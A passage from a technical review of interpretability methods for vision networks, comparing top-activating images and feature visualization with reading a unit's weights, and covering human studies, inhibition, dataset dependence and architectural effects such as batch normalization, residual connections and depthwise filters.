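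Without any example images, participants were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object lowers a unit's activation more than covering the background. With examples, accuracy rose only to between 66% and 68%, whether the examples were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch did not help more than the other examples.

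This benefit is much smaller than in the first study. The result weakens the main argument for feature visualization, since images that isolate the cause of an activation should have had a clear advantage in this task.

### Other networks and less extreme images

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the original task to 767 units in nine models, including InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and newer networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate for every model when the examples were photographs. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, even though some were far larger or had been trained on hundreds of millions of images. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model.

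The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on a much larger collection of images with captions. They still took the examples from the extremes but used less extreme test photographs. When the strongly activating test photograph came from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

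An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do. The researchers also found no separate cluster of activations at the top that might have meant the unit behaves differently on the strongest images. Top-activating images therefore seem to help people recognize other extreme images much more than they help them understand the unit's ordinary responses.

A computer program can do the original task about as well as people. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a model of visual similarity to choose the test image that looked more like the examples. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's at 0.80, close to the maximum that noise in the human data allows. When they used the program to pick easy and hard units in advance, new participants found the same units easy and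 hard.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. However, the program uses only the units' example images, so its success suggests that people could also do well by matching similar pictures, without forming a correct idea of what a unit detects.

### Doubts about the scores

A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) revealed another shortcut. The experiment replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should provide almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

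They could do this because the least activating images were still shown. If those all show corn, for instance, a person can rule out a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit detects. Showing the least activating images may therefore help partly by letting people eliminate wrong answers.

The shortcut also distorts comparisons between models. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50 when the results are measured from these new baselines instead of from 50%.

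Colin and colleagues had participants either click where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or describe the feature in words, instead of choosing between two images. The study covered six vision transformers and used features found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units, so its scores don't carry over to convolutional units. Still, it is a useful warning that participants were most confident about the features of the DINOv2 model, although they were worst at locating them.

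Low scores may also be due to the units rather than the images. Colin and colleagues (2024) compared single units in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with mixtures of units, found by applying non-negative matrix factorization to the activations. The 481 participants matched images more reliably for the mixtures, especially in deeper layers, as one would expect from superposition. The result is also compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding, since these mixtures were fitted to the activations rather than chosen at random.

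### Few recognizable objects in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues generated 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the fifth convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer. In the output layer, where each unit stands for one class, they did so for 59.3% of units.

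These results seem to conflict with the high accuracy in the prediction studies because the two kinds of study measured different things. Gale and colleagues told participants to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a perfectly clear curve detector would have failed. The researchers also used synthetic images, which had been less helpful than photographs in the other experiments. Their study shows that few hidden units in AlexNet have synthetic images that people recognize as one kind of object, but it doesn't show how many units detect simpler patterns.

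### The missing comparison with filters

The explanations in all of these studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, were images that activate or fail to activate a unit, sometimes with a map of where in the image the unit activates. None of the studies showed participants a first-layer filter, a decoded filter or a diagram of weights.

The experiments therefore can't show whether top-activating images explain units better than weights do. The same tasks could test this if one group of participants saw a unit's decoded filter, another saw its top crops, and both predicted the unit's response to the same new images. The task with the covered squares would be particularly suitable, because a filter shows where in the receptive field a change should matter.

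## What the top-activating images do not show

Even without an experiment that directly compares the two methods, one can look for cases where top-activating images mislead and check whether reading the weights would have prevented the mistake. It would have prevented some of these mistakes, but in other cases reading the weights has a similar problem.

### Patterns that lower the activation

Top-activating images tend to leave out encoded absences, the patterns whose presence lowers a unit's activation. Hesse and colleagues explain that a unit can encode an absence through a negative weight on a unit in a lower layer that detects the pattern. The encoding unit also needs some positive input, such as another pattern or the bias, to stay active when the pattern is missing.

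To demonstrate this, they trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or purple, and half also had a green one. The network has two first-layer units, one for green and one for red and blue, and two outputs, one for each class. All its filters are 1 × 1, and it has no biases.

The output for "no green pixel" has a positive weight on the red-and-blue unit and a negative weight on the green unit. Suppose that these weights are 1 and −20, and that every coloured pixel adds 1 to the total of its unit:

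| Image | Red-and-blue total | Green total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 red or blue pixels | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The same pixels and a green one | 10 | 1 | −10 |

(The real network averages over all positions, which only divides both outputs by the same number.)

The patches that most strongly activate this output contain red and blue pixels. Someone who saw only those patches would take the output for a detector of red and blue, even though both classes contain these colours equally often. The two weights immediately show the role of green, as do the least activating patches, which contain the green pixel.

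Hesse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in classifiers trained on photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation and pasted a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner of each. These are the mean activations for ResNet-50 and for VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16:

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
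|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the unit | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the unit | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches had little effect, so covering a corner does not by itself lower the activation much. But the least activating patches removed most of the activation, although the rest of each image still contained whatever had activated the unit. With 64 × 64 patches, the average activations fell below zero. The effect was weaker in the middle of ResNet-50, where the least activating patches lowered the mean from 0.47 to 0.38 in one layer and from 0.26 to 0.18 in another.

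Hesse and colleagues found statistically significant inhibition in all 512 VGG19 units and in 2,036 of the 2,048 ResNet-50 units. These counts are less surprising than they sound because almost any unit with negative weights has some patch that lowers its activation, and the test used the patches that lower it most. The size of the drop in activation is better evidence that inhibition matters.

Some of the inhibiting patterns came from similar classes. For example, one unit that helps ResNet-50 recognize Border collies had Leonbergers, another dog breed, in some of its least activating patches. This would help the network tell similar breeds apart. However, Hesse and colleagues picked three of the eight least activating patches by hand for these illustrations, and the full sets were more mixed.

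Inhibition also affects the network's answers. When Hesse and colleagues pasted the patches that least activated an important unit around the border of correctly classified images, ResNet-50's answer changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect was probably not due to inhibition, since a patch of another animal is also evidence for that animal. When they prevented the patches from raising any unit's activation, the answer changed 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

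The remedy is to look at the images with the lowest pre-ReLU values as well as those with the highest. Feature visualization can do the same by changing an image to minimize the activation. But a least-activating photograph is as ambiguous as a top-activating one.

Reading the weights would have prevented the mistake in the green-pixel network. In a deeper network, one can look up which lower units have large negative weights but must still find out what those units detect. Expanded weights may hide the inhibition if positive and negative paths cancel.

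A negative weight also doesn't explain why the inhibition is there. The filter (1, −1) from the lamp example meets the definition of an encoded absence, but its negative weight only cancels the daylight.

### Suppressing images in the visual cortex

Some neurons in the brain also have patterns that suppress them. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, recorded from macaque V4 and found that photographs could push many neurons' responses above their usual level or well below it. They measured this with skewness, which is about 0 when responses are distributed symmetrically and about 2 when the distribution has a single long tail of strong responses. The median was 0.87 for the V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 after the ReLU.

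The researchers then trained a model of each neuron, ran 500,000 photographs through it, and selected the ten with the highest predicted responses (the neuron's "preferred" images) and the ten with the lowest (its "anti-preferred" images). In a later recording session, the typical response to preferred images was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the typical response to anti-preferred images was at the 5.5th. The anti-preferred images suppressed the neurons, lowering the firing rate below its level for a blank grey screen.

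Images from both ends of the response range helped predict responses to new photographs. With fewer than 5,000 training images, a model of a V4 neuron did better when trained on both preferred and anti-preferred images than on random ones, but worse when trained on only one extreme. For ResNet-50 units, preferred images alone were better than random ones, and adding anti-preferred images improved predictions considerably.

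People benefited less consistently from seeing the least activating images. Gondur and colleagues asked participants which of two images would produce the larger response. For modelled V4 neurons, participants did best after seeing both preferred and least activating images, and did about as well with preferred images alone as with no examples. For ResNet-50 units, preferred images alone worked as well as both kinds together. The least activating images of an artificial unit may therefore contain information that a computer model can use but people don't notice. Part of the reason may be that ties at zero after the ReLU make the choice of least activating images arbitrary.

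### The rest of the activation range

Looking at both extremes still leaves out nearly all of the images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much they matter in ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the correct labels. They then added up the changes, ignoring their sign, starting with the images that activated the unit most. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, the averages over all units were:

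| Most activating images included | Share of the dataset | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images has more than seven times the average effect, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. The effect is more concentrated in deep layers. The top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect in the last stage of ResNet-50, but only 12% in the first layer. This measure may overstate the importance of ordinary images somewhat, because it includes thousands of tiny changes in probability that don't affect the network's answer.

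A unit can also respond to different things at weaker activations. Unit 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at its top nine images would miss the animals. Unit 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

One can check for this by sampling across the whole range:

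1. Record the unit's value for every image in the dataset, before the ReLU.
2. Sort the images and divide them into bands, such as the top 0.1%, the next 1%, the next 10% and so on.
3. Draw images at random from each band.
4. Compare how often each subject occurs in the band with how often it occurs in the whole dataset.

The last step matters because most images in the lower bands have little to do with the unit. If 10% of the dataset shows dogs, a band in which 40% of the images show dogs is evidence that the unit responds to them, even though most of the band shows something else. A band with only 10% is no evidence of this. A handful of images is too few to detect such a difference, which may be one reason people's predictions are worse for less extreme images.

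Oikarinen and Weng automated the search by describing a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. The description of unit 136 starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Unlike a single label, such a sum predicts the unit's activation for every image, so one can test it on new images.

### Testing a description on ordinary images

Researchers often test a description of a unit by asking people whether it fits the top-activating images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. If a unit responds only to Dalmatians, the description "animal" fits all of its top images, even though most animals don't activate it.

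They instead calculate the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the described concept over the whole dataset. Here is a dataset of eight images:

| Images | Activation of each | "Dalmatian" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dalmatians | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 other animals | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 cars | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both descriptions have perfect recall, but "Dalmatian" has a correlation of 1 with the activations and "animal" only 0.33.

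Having people label the whole dataset would cost about $600 for each description. Labelling a small random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show lizards, a sample of 90 will usually contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used an image-and-text model to estimate where the concept was likely to appear, and chose images more often when both the estimate and the activation were high. They corrected for this by giving those images less weight in the calculation. This method reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

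They used this method to compare five ways of generating descriptions for 100 units in the last stage of ResNet-50. The average correlations were between 0.13 and 0.21. Oikarinen and Weng's method, the only one designed to describe the whole range, scored highest. A correlation of 0.21 means the description accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation.

Errors in the labels probably lowered these scores, and each description could use only one concept. In a separate test with automatic scoring, a version of Oikarinen and Weng's method scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of 4.4. Even the longer descriptions account for less than a tenth of the variation, so short descriptions leave out most of what these units respond to.

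The same filter produces a unit's weak and strong activations, so reading the weights wouldn't limit the reader to the strongest responses. But if unit 136 responds to dogs through many small weights, a weight diagram could leave out the dogs, as the top images do.

### What a unit ignores

Top-activating images may also fail to show which properties of an image the unit ignores. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains this with two kinds of neuron in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes at a certain angle and position, much like a Gabor filter followed by a ReLU. A complex cell also needs the right angle, but the stripes can be in any position.

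A standard model of a complex cell combines two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the position of the stripes in the image is φ, the filters respond with A cos φ and A sin φ, where A depends on the contrast. The cell adds up their squares:

(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A².

The cell's response does not depend on position. In a cell with less perfect invariance, one position might produce a slightly stronger response than the others. Feature visualization would then tend to find that position, and the resulting image would look just like the one for a simple cell.

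Cadena and colleagues' remedy is to optimize a whole set of images together, maximizing

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term of the objective is the total activation, and the second is higher for images that look natural. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, measured by their activations in the layer below. Using the average distance instead could produce two groups of near-identical images. The researchers increased λ, which makes the images more varied, as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

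One study tested 256 units in a middle layer of VGG19. When a unit's activation was allowed to fall by at most 10%, the smallest distance between images could be increased by a factor of 2 to about 100. Units in an untrained network allowed much less variation, so the trained network had learned to ignore these differences.

One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the grid's position or angle. Another responded to a circular shape that could vary in colour and size but had to be in the lower half of the unit's receptive field. A single image of either pattern wouldn't show which properties affect the unit's response.

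A set of varied images may still miss some of what activates a unit. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, searched for generated images that produced a chosen activation level in units of a ResNet-50. They started some searches from a unit's best image and others from random images. In two middle layers, the searches from random images found images that differed from the best image about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much as those found by starting from the best image, and the ratio was larger in the deepest layers.

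The conclusion that units have several separate peaks, with no path of high activation between them, assumes that a search from one peak can reach everything connected to it. If the conclusion is correct, exploring small changes to one top image would miss the other peaks. Starting from several different photographs would help find them.

How useful the weights are depends on how many layers back one traces them. If a unit ignores position, its filter may have positive weights on several detectors in the previous layer that respond to the same stripes in different positions, which makes the invariance visible. When these detectors are projected into pixels, they can cancel out and leave a blank picture, as with the striped-texture detector.

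### The choice of dataset

The same unit can seem to detect different things in different datasets. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to a small ResNet trained to recognize scenes. They labelled 123 units twice, using two parts of the Broden dataset called ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty of the units received very different labels:

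| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Score | Label from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues counted three of these units among the 60 but left out unit 435 because its labels are closely related. All the scores are above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04, so a user with only one dataset would have had no warning that another dataset could give a different label.

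The datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for horses, 3 for pool tables and 1 for everything else. In a dataset without horses, its top images all show pool tables. Some of the 60 units may be polysemantic in this way, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the label from one dataset against the other, the label's score was usually below the threshold.

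In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an even more misleading version of this problem in BERT, a language model that represents a sentence by 768 activations in its last layer. They took four collections of text and ranked the sentences in each by the activation of a single unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question website asked about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels described people handling objects. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

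Random directions in the space of activations looked just as meaningful as single units. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top-activating sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for single units and 14% for randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The top sentences in any direction are therefore often close neighbours with a shared topic. In the same way, the ten northernmost towns of a country may share a dialect, but the northernmost towns of another country will have a different one. The annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since some found patterns far more often than others.

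The illusion may be weaker in image classifiers. In AlexNet, random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did. Still, a clear pattern in one set of top images isn't enough to show that a unit represents that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training images. Combining the datasets before ranking also helps, because it shows whether horses or pool tables activate the unit more. But the combined ranking can hide a pattern that is only slightly weaker. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten activations from two datasets overlapped 38% of the time.

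A unit's weights don't depend on the dataset used to examine it, so reading them avoids this problem in the first layer. In deeper layers, the problem can return because interpreting a weight depends on how the lower unit is labeled. If one dataset suggests that the lower unit detects horses and another suggests that it detects pool tables, the meaning of the weight is just as uncertain.

### Synthetic images take a different path

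Feature visualization doesn't depend on a dataset of examples in the same way, but its images may activate a unit for different reasons than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known class. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in lower layers as photographs of cats.

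They measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced in each layer, and rescaled it. A value of 1 means a synthetic image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A value of 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of different classes are to each other.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the values were close to 0. In many of these layers, a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

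Some difference in the earliest layers isn't a problem, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs. The test covered only one method of feature visualization and only output units, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch is for hidden units.

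Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one can learn about a unit from its most and least activating images alone, even if one finds them perfectly. Suppose one knows both images and their activations, and wants to predict the activation for a new image. Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. They proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least that much. They also proved that no rule can reliably predict whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

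A similar limit applies even to linear units with more than one input. Take two units with inputs a and b between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9a + 0.1b and g = 0.1a + 0.9b.

The functions f and g both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

The best input for a linear unit is proportional to its filter when the length of the whole input is limited. The theorem doesn't contradict this rule, because it limits each pixel separately. With a limit on length, the best inputs for f and g would be proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which would reveal the difference between them. Changing the limit doesn't generally help with deeper units, because their effective filter varies from image to image and a single image can reveal only one version of it.

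The theorem concerns the worst case. Trained units may be much more regular than the counterexamples in the proof, and people used synthetic images to predict extreme activations with some success. But the theorem rules out a guarantee, so one has to check an interpretation based on the extremes against other images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining it with dataset images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show unrelated pictures while barely changing how it handles photographs.

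The weights of f and g distinguish the two units immediately. For deeper units, weight diagrams often use feature visualizations to label the lower units, so an unrepresentative synthetic image can make these diagrams misleading too. Decoded filters don't use synthetic images, but different units can have the same decoded filter, since any unit whose weights cancel produces a blank picture.

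## How the architecture affects each method

A network's architecture strongly affects how well a unit's weights can be read. It matters much less for top-activating images, which helped people about equally in all nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. But it can still affect which images activate a unit most and how to interpret them.

### Pooling and stride

Many networks shrink their output with a stride instead of pooling. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time, so it produces half as many activations in each direction.

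Enlarging a decoded filter only approximates max pooling, but a stride causes no error. Take a first-layer filter [1, −1] with a stride of 2. For the pixels a, b, c and d, it outputs a − b and c − d. A second-layer filter [1, 2] then gives

(a − b) + 2(c − d) = a − b + 2c − 2d,

so the decoded filter is [1, −1, 2, −2]. The only change to the procedure is that the copies of the lower filter go two pixels apart instead of one.

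Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, showed that networks can do without pooling. They replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolutional layer that has a stride of 2. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network without pooling had an error rate of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a network of the same size that kept its pooling layers.

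If a network has no pooling, a deconvolutional network has no positions of maxima to record, so it can project a unit back to the pixels without an input image, much as the decoding algorithm does. Springenberg and colleagues tried this on a network trained on ImageNet. The first three layers gave clear patterns, although Gabor filters appeared only in the third. The projections from higher layers had no sharp, recognizable structure.

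"Striving for Simplicity" argues that higher units respond to many versions of a pattern, so no single picture represents them, but an input image selects one version. The paper also compares projections with and without the recorded positions of the maxima, after replacing the trained network's strides with max pooling. The deconvolutional network failed completely without those positions.

They proposed a different method, guided backpropagation, which worked equally well with and without them. It differs from an ordinary gradient and from a deconvolutional network in how it passes values down through a ReLU:

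| Value before the ReLU on the way up | Value arriving on the way down | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation passes a value back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on for the image and the value is positive. Because it needs an image, it can mark the relevant parts of a top-activating crop but can't be used to read weights alone. It also discards everything that lowers the activation, so it can't show that a unit encodes the absence of something.

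### Batch normalization

Many networks rescale the output of each convolutional unit before the ReLU. The most common way to do this is batch normalization, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β:

γ(w · x + b − μ) / σ + β.

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they are fixed, so the whole step is linear and one can fold it into the filter and the bias:

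w′ = γw / σ and b′ = γ(b − μ) / σ + β.

Suppose a unit has the filter [−1, 0, 1] and a bias of 0, with μ = 2, σ = 4, γ = −2 and β = 1. The folded filter is [0.5, 0, −0.5] and the folded bias is 2. Because γ is negative, the unit responds to edges that are bright on the left, although its original weights look like a detector for edges that are bright on the right.

Folding also matters for weight diagrams that show only the largest weights. A unit with small weights and a large γ/σ can have more influence than one with large weights and a small γ/σ, so folding should come before selecting the largest weights.

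The main risk with top-activating images is forgetting to switch the network out of training mode. Each image's activation then depends on the other images in its batch, so the ranking changes with the order of the dataset.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier from 2022, uses layer normalization instead. This calculates the mean and standard deviation σ anew for every input, so one can't fold the division by σ into the weights. A decoded filter for such a network is at best correct up to a scale that varies from image to image.

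### Bottleneck layers

Large filters require many weights when a layer's input has many channels. For example, a layer with 192 input channels and 32 units with 5 × 5 filters has 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. If a layer of 1 × 1 filters, called a bottleneck, first reduces the 192 channels to 16, the two layers together have only 15,872 weights.

Voss and colleagues skip the bottlenecks of InceptionV1 because so much information has to fit into so few units that many of them are polysemantic. A small example has three inputs, a, b and c, and two bottleneck units:

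p = a + c and q = b + c.

If two bottleneck units compute p = a + c and q = b + c, where a, b and c are unrelated patterns, each unit responds to two of them. When a unit above them computes p − q, c cancels and the result is a − b. The expanded weights from a, b and c to the upper unit are (1, −1, 0), which are much easier to interpret than a positive weight on one polysemantic unit and a negative weight on another.

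In this example, the expanded weights are also exact. The three inputs come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative, and the bottleneck has no negative weights. This means p and q can't be negative either, so a ReLU after the bottleneck changes nothing. If the bottleneck had negative weights, its ReLUs could output zero and the expanded weights could be wrong.

If the top-activating images of p happened to show only pattern c, an analyst might conclude that the upper unit responds to c as well. Skipping bottleneck units therefore makes sense when collecting images too, or at least collecting many images for each.

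### Global average pooling

In many classifiers, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each unit's output to its average over all positions. The score for a class is then a weighted sum of these averages.

Averaging is linear, so this part of the network is easy to read. If a unit has a weight of 2 for "keyboard" and its average activation is 3, it adds 6 to the "keyboard" score. It therefore makes sense to rank images for a last-layer unit by the unit's average activation.

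The filters in the last few layers before global average pooling are harder to interpret. In some networks, Voss and colleagues found horizontal bands in the weights of these layers.

A likely reason is that pooling discards all information about position, so the last layers are the last place the network can use it. In photographs, vertical position is especially informative because the sky is usually above the ground. A filter with horizontal bands can detect that one thing is above another, regardless of how far left or right they are.

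Whatever their cause, the bands have little to do with an object's outline. If the top-activating images of such a unit show dogs, its weights probably won't look like a dog. The bands may show which parts tend to be above which others, but identifying those parts still requires labels for the input channels.

### Residual connections

In a network with residual connections, the decoding algorithm has no single lower filter to put in place of a weight.

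ResNet-50 consists of blocks that each compute a change to their input and add it to that input. If the first block computes A and one ignores the ReLUs, its output is x + Ax, or (I + A)x, where I stands for leaving the input unchanged. After a second block, B, the output is

(I + B)(I + A)x = (I + A + B + BA)x.

The four terms are four paths. The input can skip both blocks, go through only one of them, or go through both.

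Each block doubles the number of paths, so ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths. Some of its shortcuts contain a 1 × 1 convolution instead of a plain copy, but this doesn't change the number of paths. Only one path goes through all 16 blocks, while 12,870 go through exactly eight.

In a residual network, following only the path through every block can give the wrong sign for an input's effect. Suppose the first of two blocks multiplies its input by 0.5 and the second by −0.4. The input raises the output, because the weights of the four paths add up to 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9. The path through both blocks has a weight of −0.2, so following it alone would suggest that the input lowers the output.

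The gradient method for expanded weights still works, because the software adds up all the paths automatically. However, the method has to ignore the ReLUs along those paths, and the sum no longer shows what each block contributed. For a unit deep in the network, it is more practical to trace the connections through one or two blocks and label the channels there.

Top-activating images are as easy to collect in a residual network as in any other, but they may not show what a given block contributes. If a channel already detects fur after the third block and later blocks add little to it, its top images will still show fur after the tenth. Ranking images by the tenth block's own output, before the skip connection is added, shows what that block contributes.

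### Depthwise convolutions

An ordinary filter has one slice for every channel of the layer below. A depthwise convolution instead gives each channel a single slice and keeps the results separate. A pointwise convolution, which consists of 1 × 1 filters, then mixes the channels. Together they compute

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ * Xⱼ),

where Xⱼ is an input channel, Kⱼ is its slice, * means convolution, and Wᵢⱼ is a single number. With 96 input and 96 output channels and 7 × 7 filters, an ordinary layer has 451,584 weights, while the depthwise and pointwise layers have 13,920 between them.

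All the outputs share the same 96 slices and differ only in the weight they give each one. One can therefore display every depthwise filter as a small greyscale image, even in the deepest layers.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, examined the filters of many networks trained on ImageNet. Random samples of filter slices from ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet showed no visible structure, whereas depthwise filters had clear patterns at every depth.

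To group these patterns, they trained an autoencoder on more than a million filters of each size. It compressed each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and then tried to reconstruct the filter from it. By decoding evenly spaced numbers, they got a continuous series of typical filters, in which they labelled ten kinds:

- A spot that is brighter or darker than its surroundings, similar to the difference between a narrow and a wide Gaussian (a smooth, bell-shaped blob).
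- A bright or dark cross.
- An edge, in four directions, similar to the first derivative of the spot.
- A stripe with opposite stripes on either side, similar to the second derivative, in a bright and a dark version.

This covered 97% of the 7 × 7 filters in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, 95% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, 81% in HorNet-Tiny and 57% in ConvMixer. In ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, spots were most common in the early layers, and crosses became more frequent in later layers.

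A filter counted as a match if, after subtracting the average weight, its cosine similarity with a decoded pattern was above 0.7. This criterion was fairly generous. At 0.7, the pattern accounts for only about half of the filter's variation (0.7² = 0.49), so a filter's label may leave out a good part of its shape. The clusters are still real, because random 7 × 7 filters would rarely reach this level.

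Some filter shapes may reflect the architecture more than what the network recognizes. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) found that depthwise filters in layers with a stride usually resemble Gaussian blurs. This makes sense because skipping every second pixel without blurring first can turn fine stripes into false coarse ones. A blurry filter in such a layer may just smooth the image before it is shrunk.

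### Eight filters instead of thousands

In later work, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, asked how few patterns such a network needs. They replaced every trained depthwise filter with the closest match of the form *af* + *b*, where *f* is a filter from a small set and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit. When *a* is negative, a bright spot becomes a dark one, so one filter can represent both.

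They began with 50 decoded filters and repeatedly removed the one whose loss did the least harm to the accuracy of ConvNeXtV2-Tiny. After adding variations of the best ten and repeating the search, they were left with eight. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after the replacement, without any further training:

| | ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | ConvNeXtV2-Huge | HorNet-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trained filters | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
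| Original accuracy | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Eight selected filters | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| Ten evenly spaced decoded filters | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The HorNet result is the most surprising, because the search used only ConvNeXtV2. The ten evenly spaced filters are a better comparison than the random ones, since they came from the same autoencoder. Their poor results in ConvNeXtV2 show that a few smooth, typical-looking filters aren't enough.

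Two of the eight filters are derivatives of Gaussians, one is a spot with a darker surround, and one is a narrow Gaussian. The other four resemble simple differences between neighbouring pixels. In one of these, the largest weight is 0.94, one row below the centre, and the next largest is only −0.23, at the centre. This filter mostly copies the value from one row down, which moves the channel's content up by a pixel. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) found that filters calculated from Gaussian-type formulas worked almost as well as the learned ones.

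Ordinary filters may also be simpler than they look. Frija-Altarac and Toews trained networks whose filters could combine only a uniform patch, a horizontal gradient and a vertical gradient. A ResNet kept 94% of its usual accuracy and VGG16 kept 92%. One could therefore try to summarize the nine weights of a 3 × 3 slice as an overall strength and an arrow for the gradient. However, the experiment shows only that networks can work with such filters, not that the rest of an ordinary trained filter is unimportant.

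### What the shape of a depthwise filter leaves out

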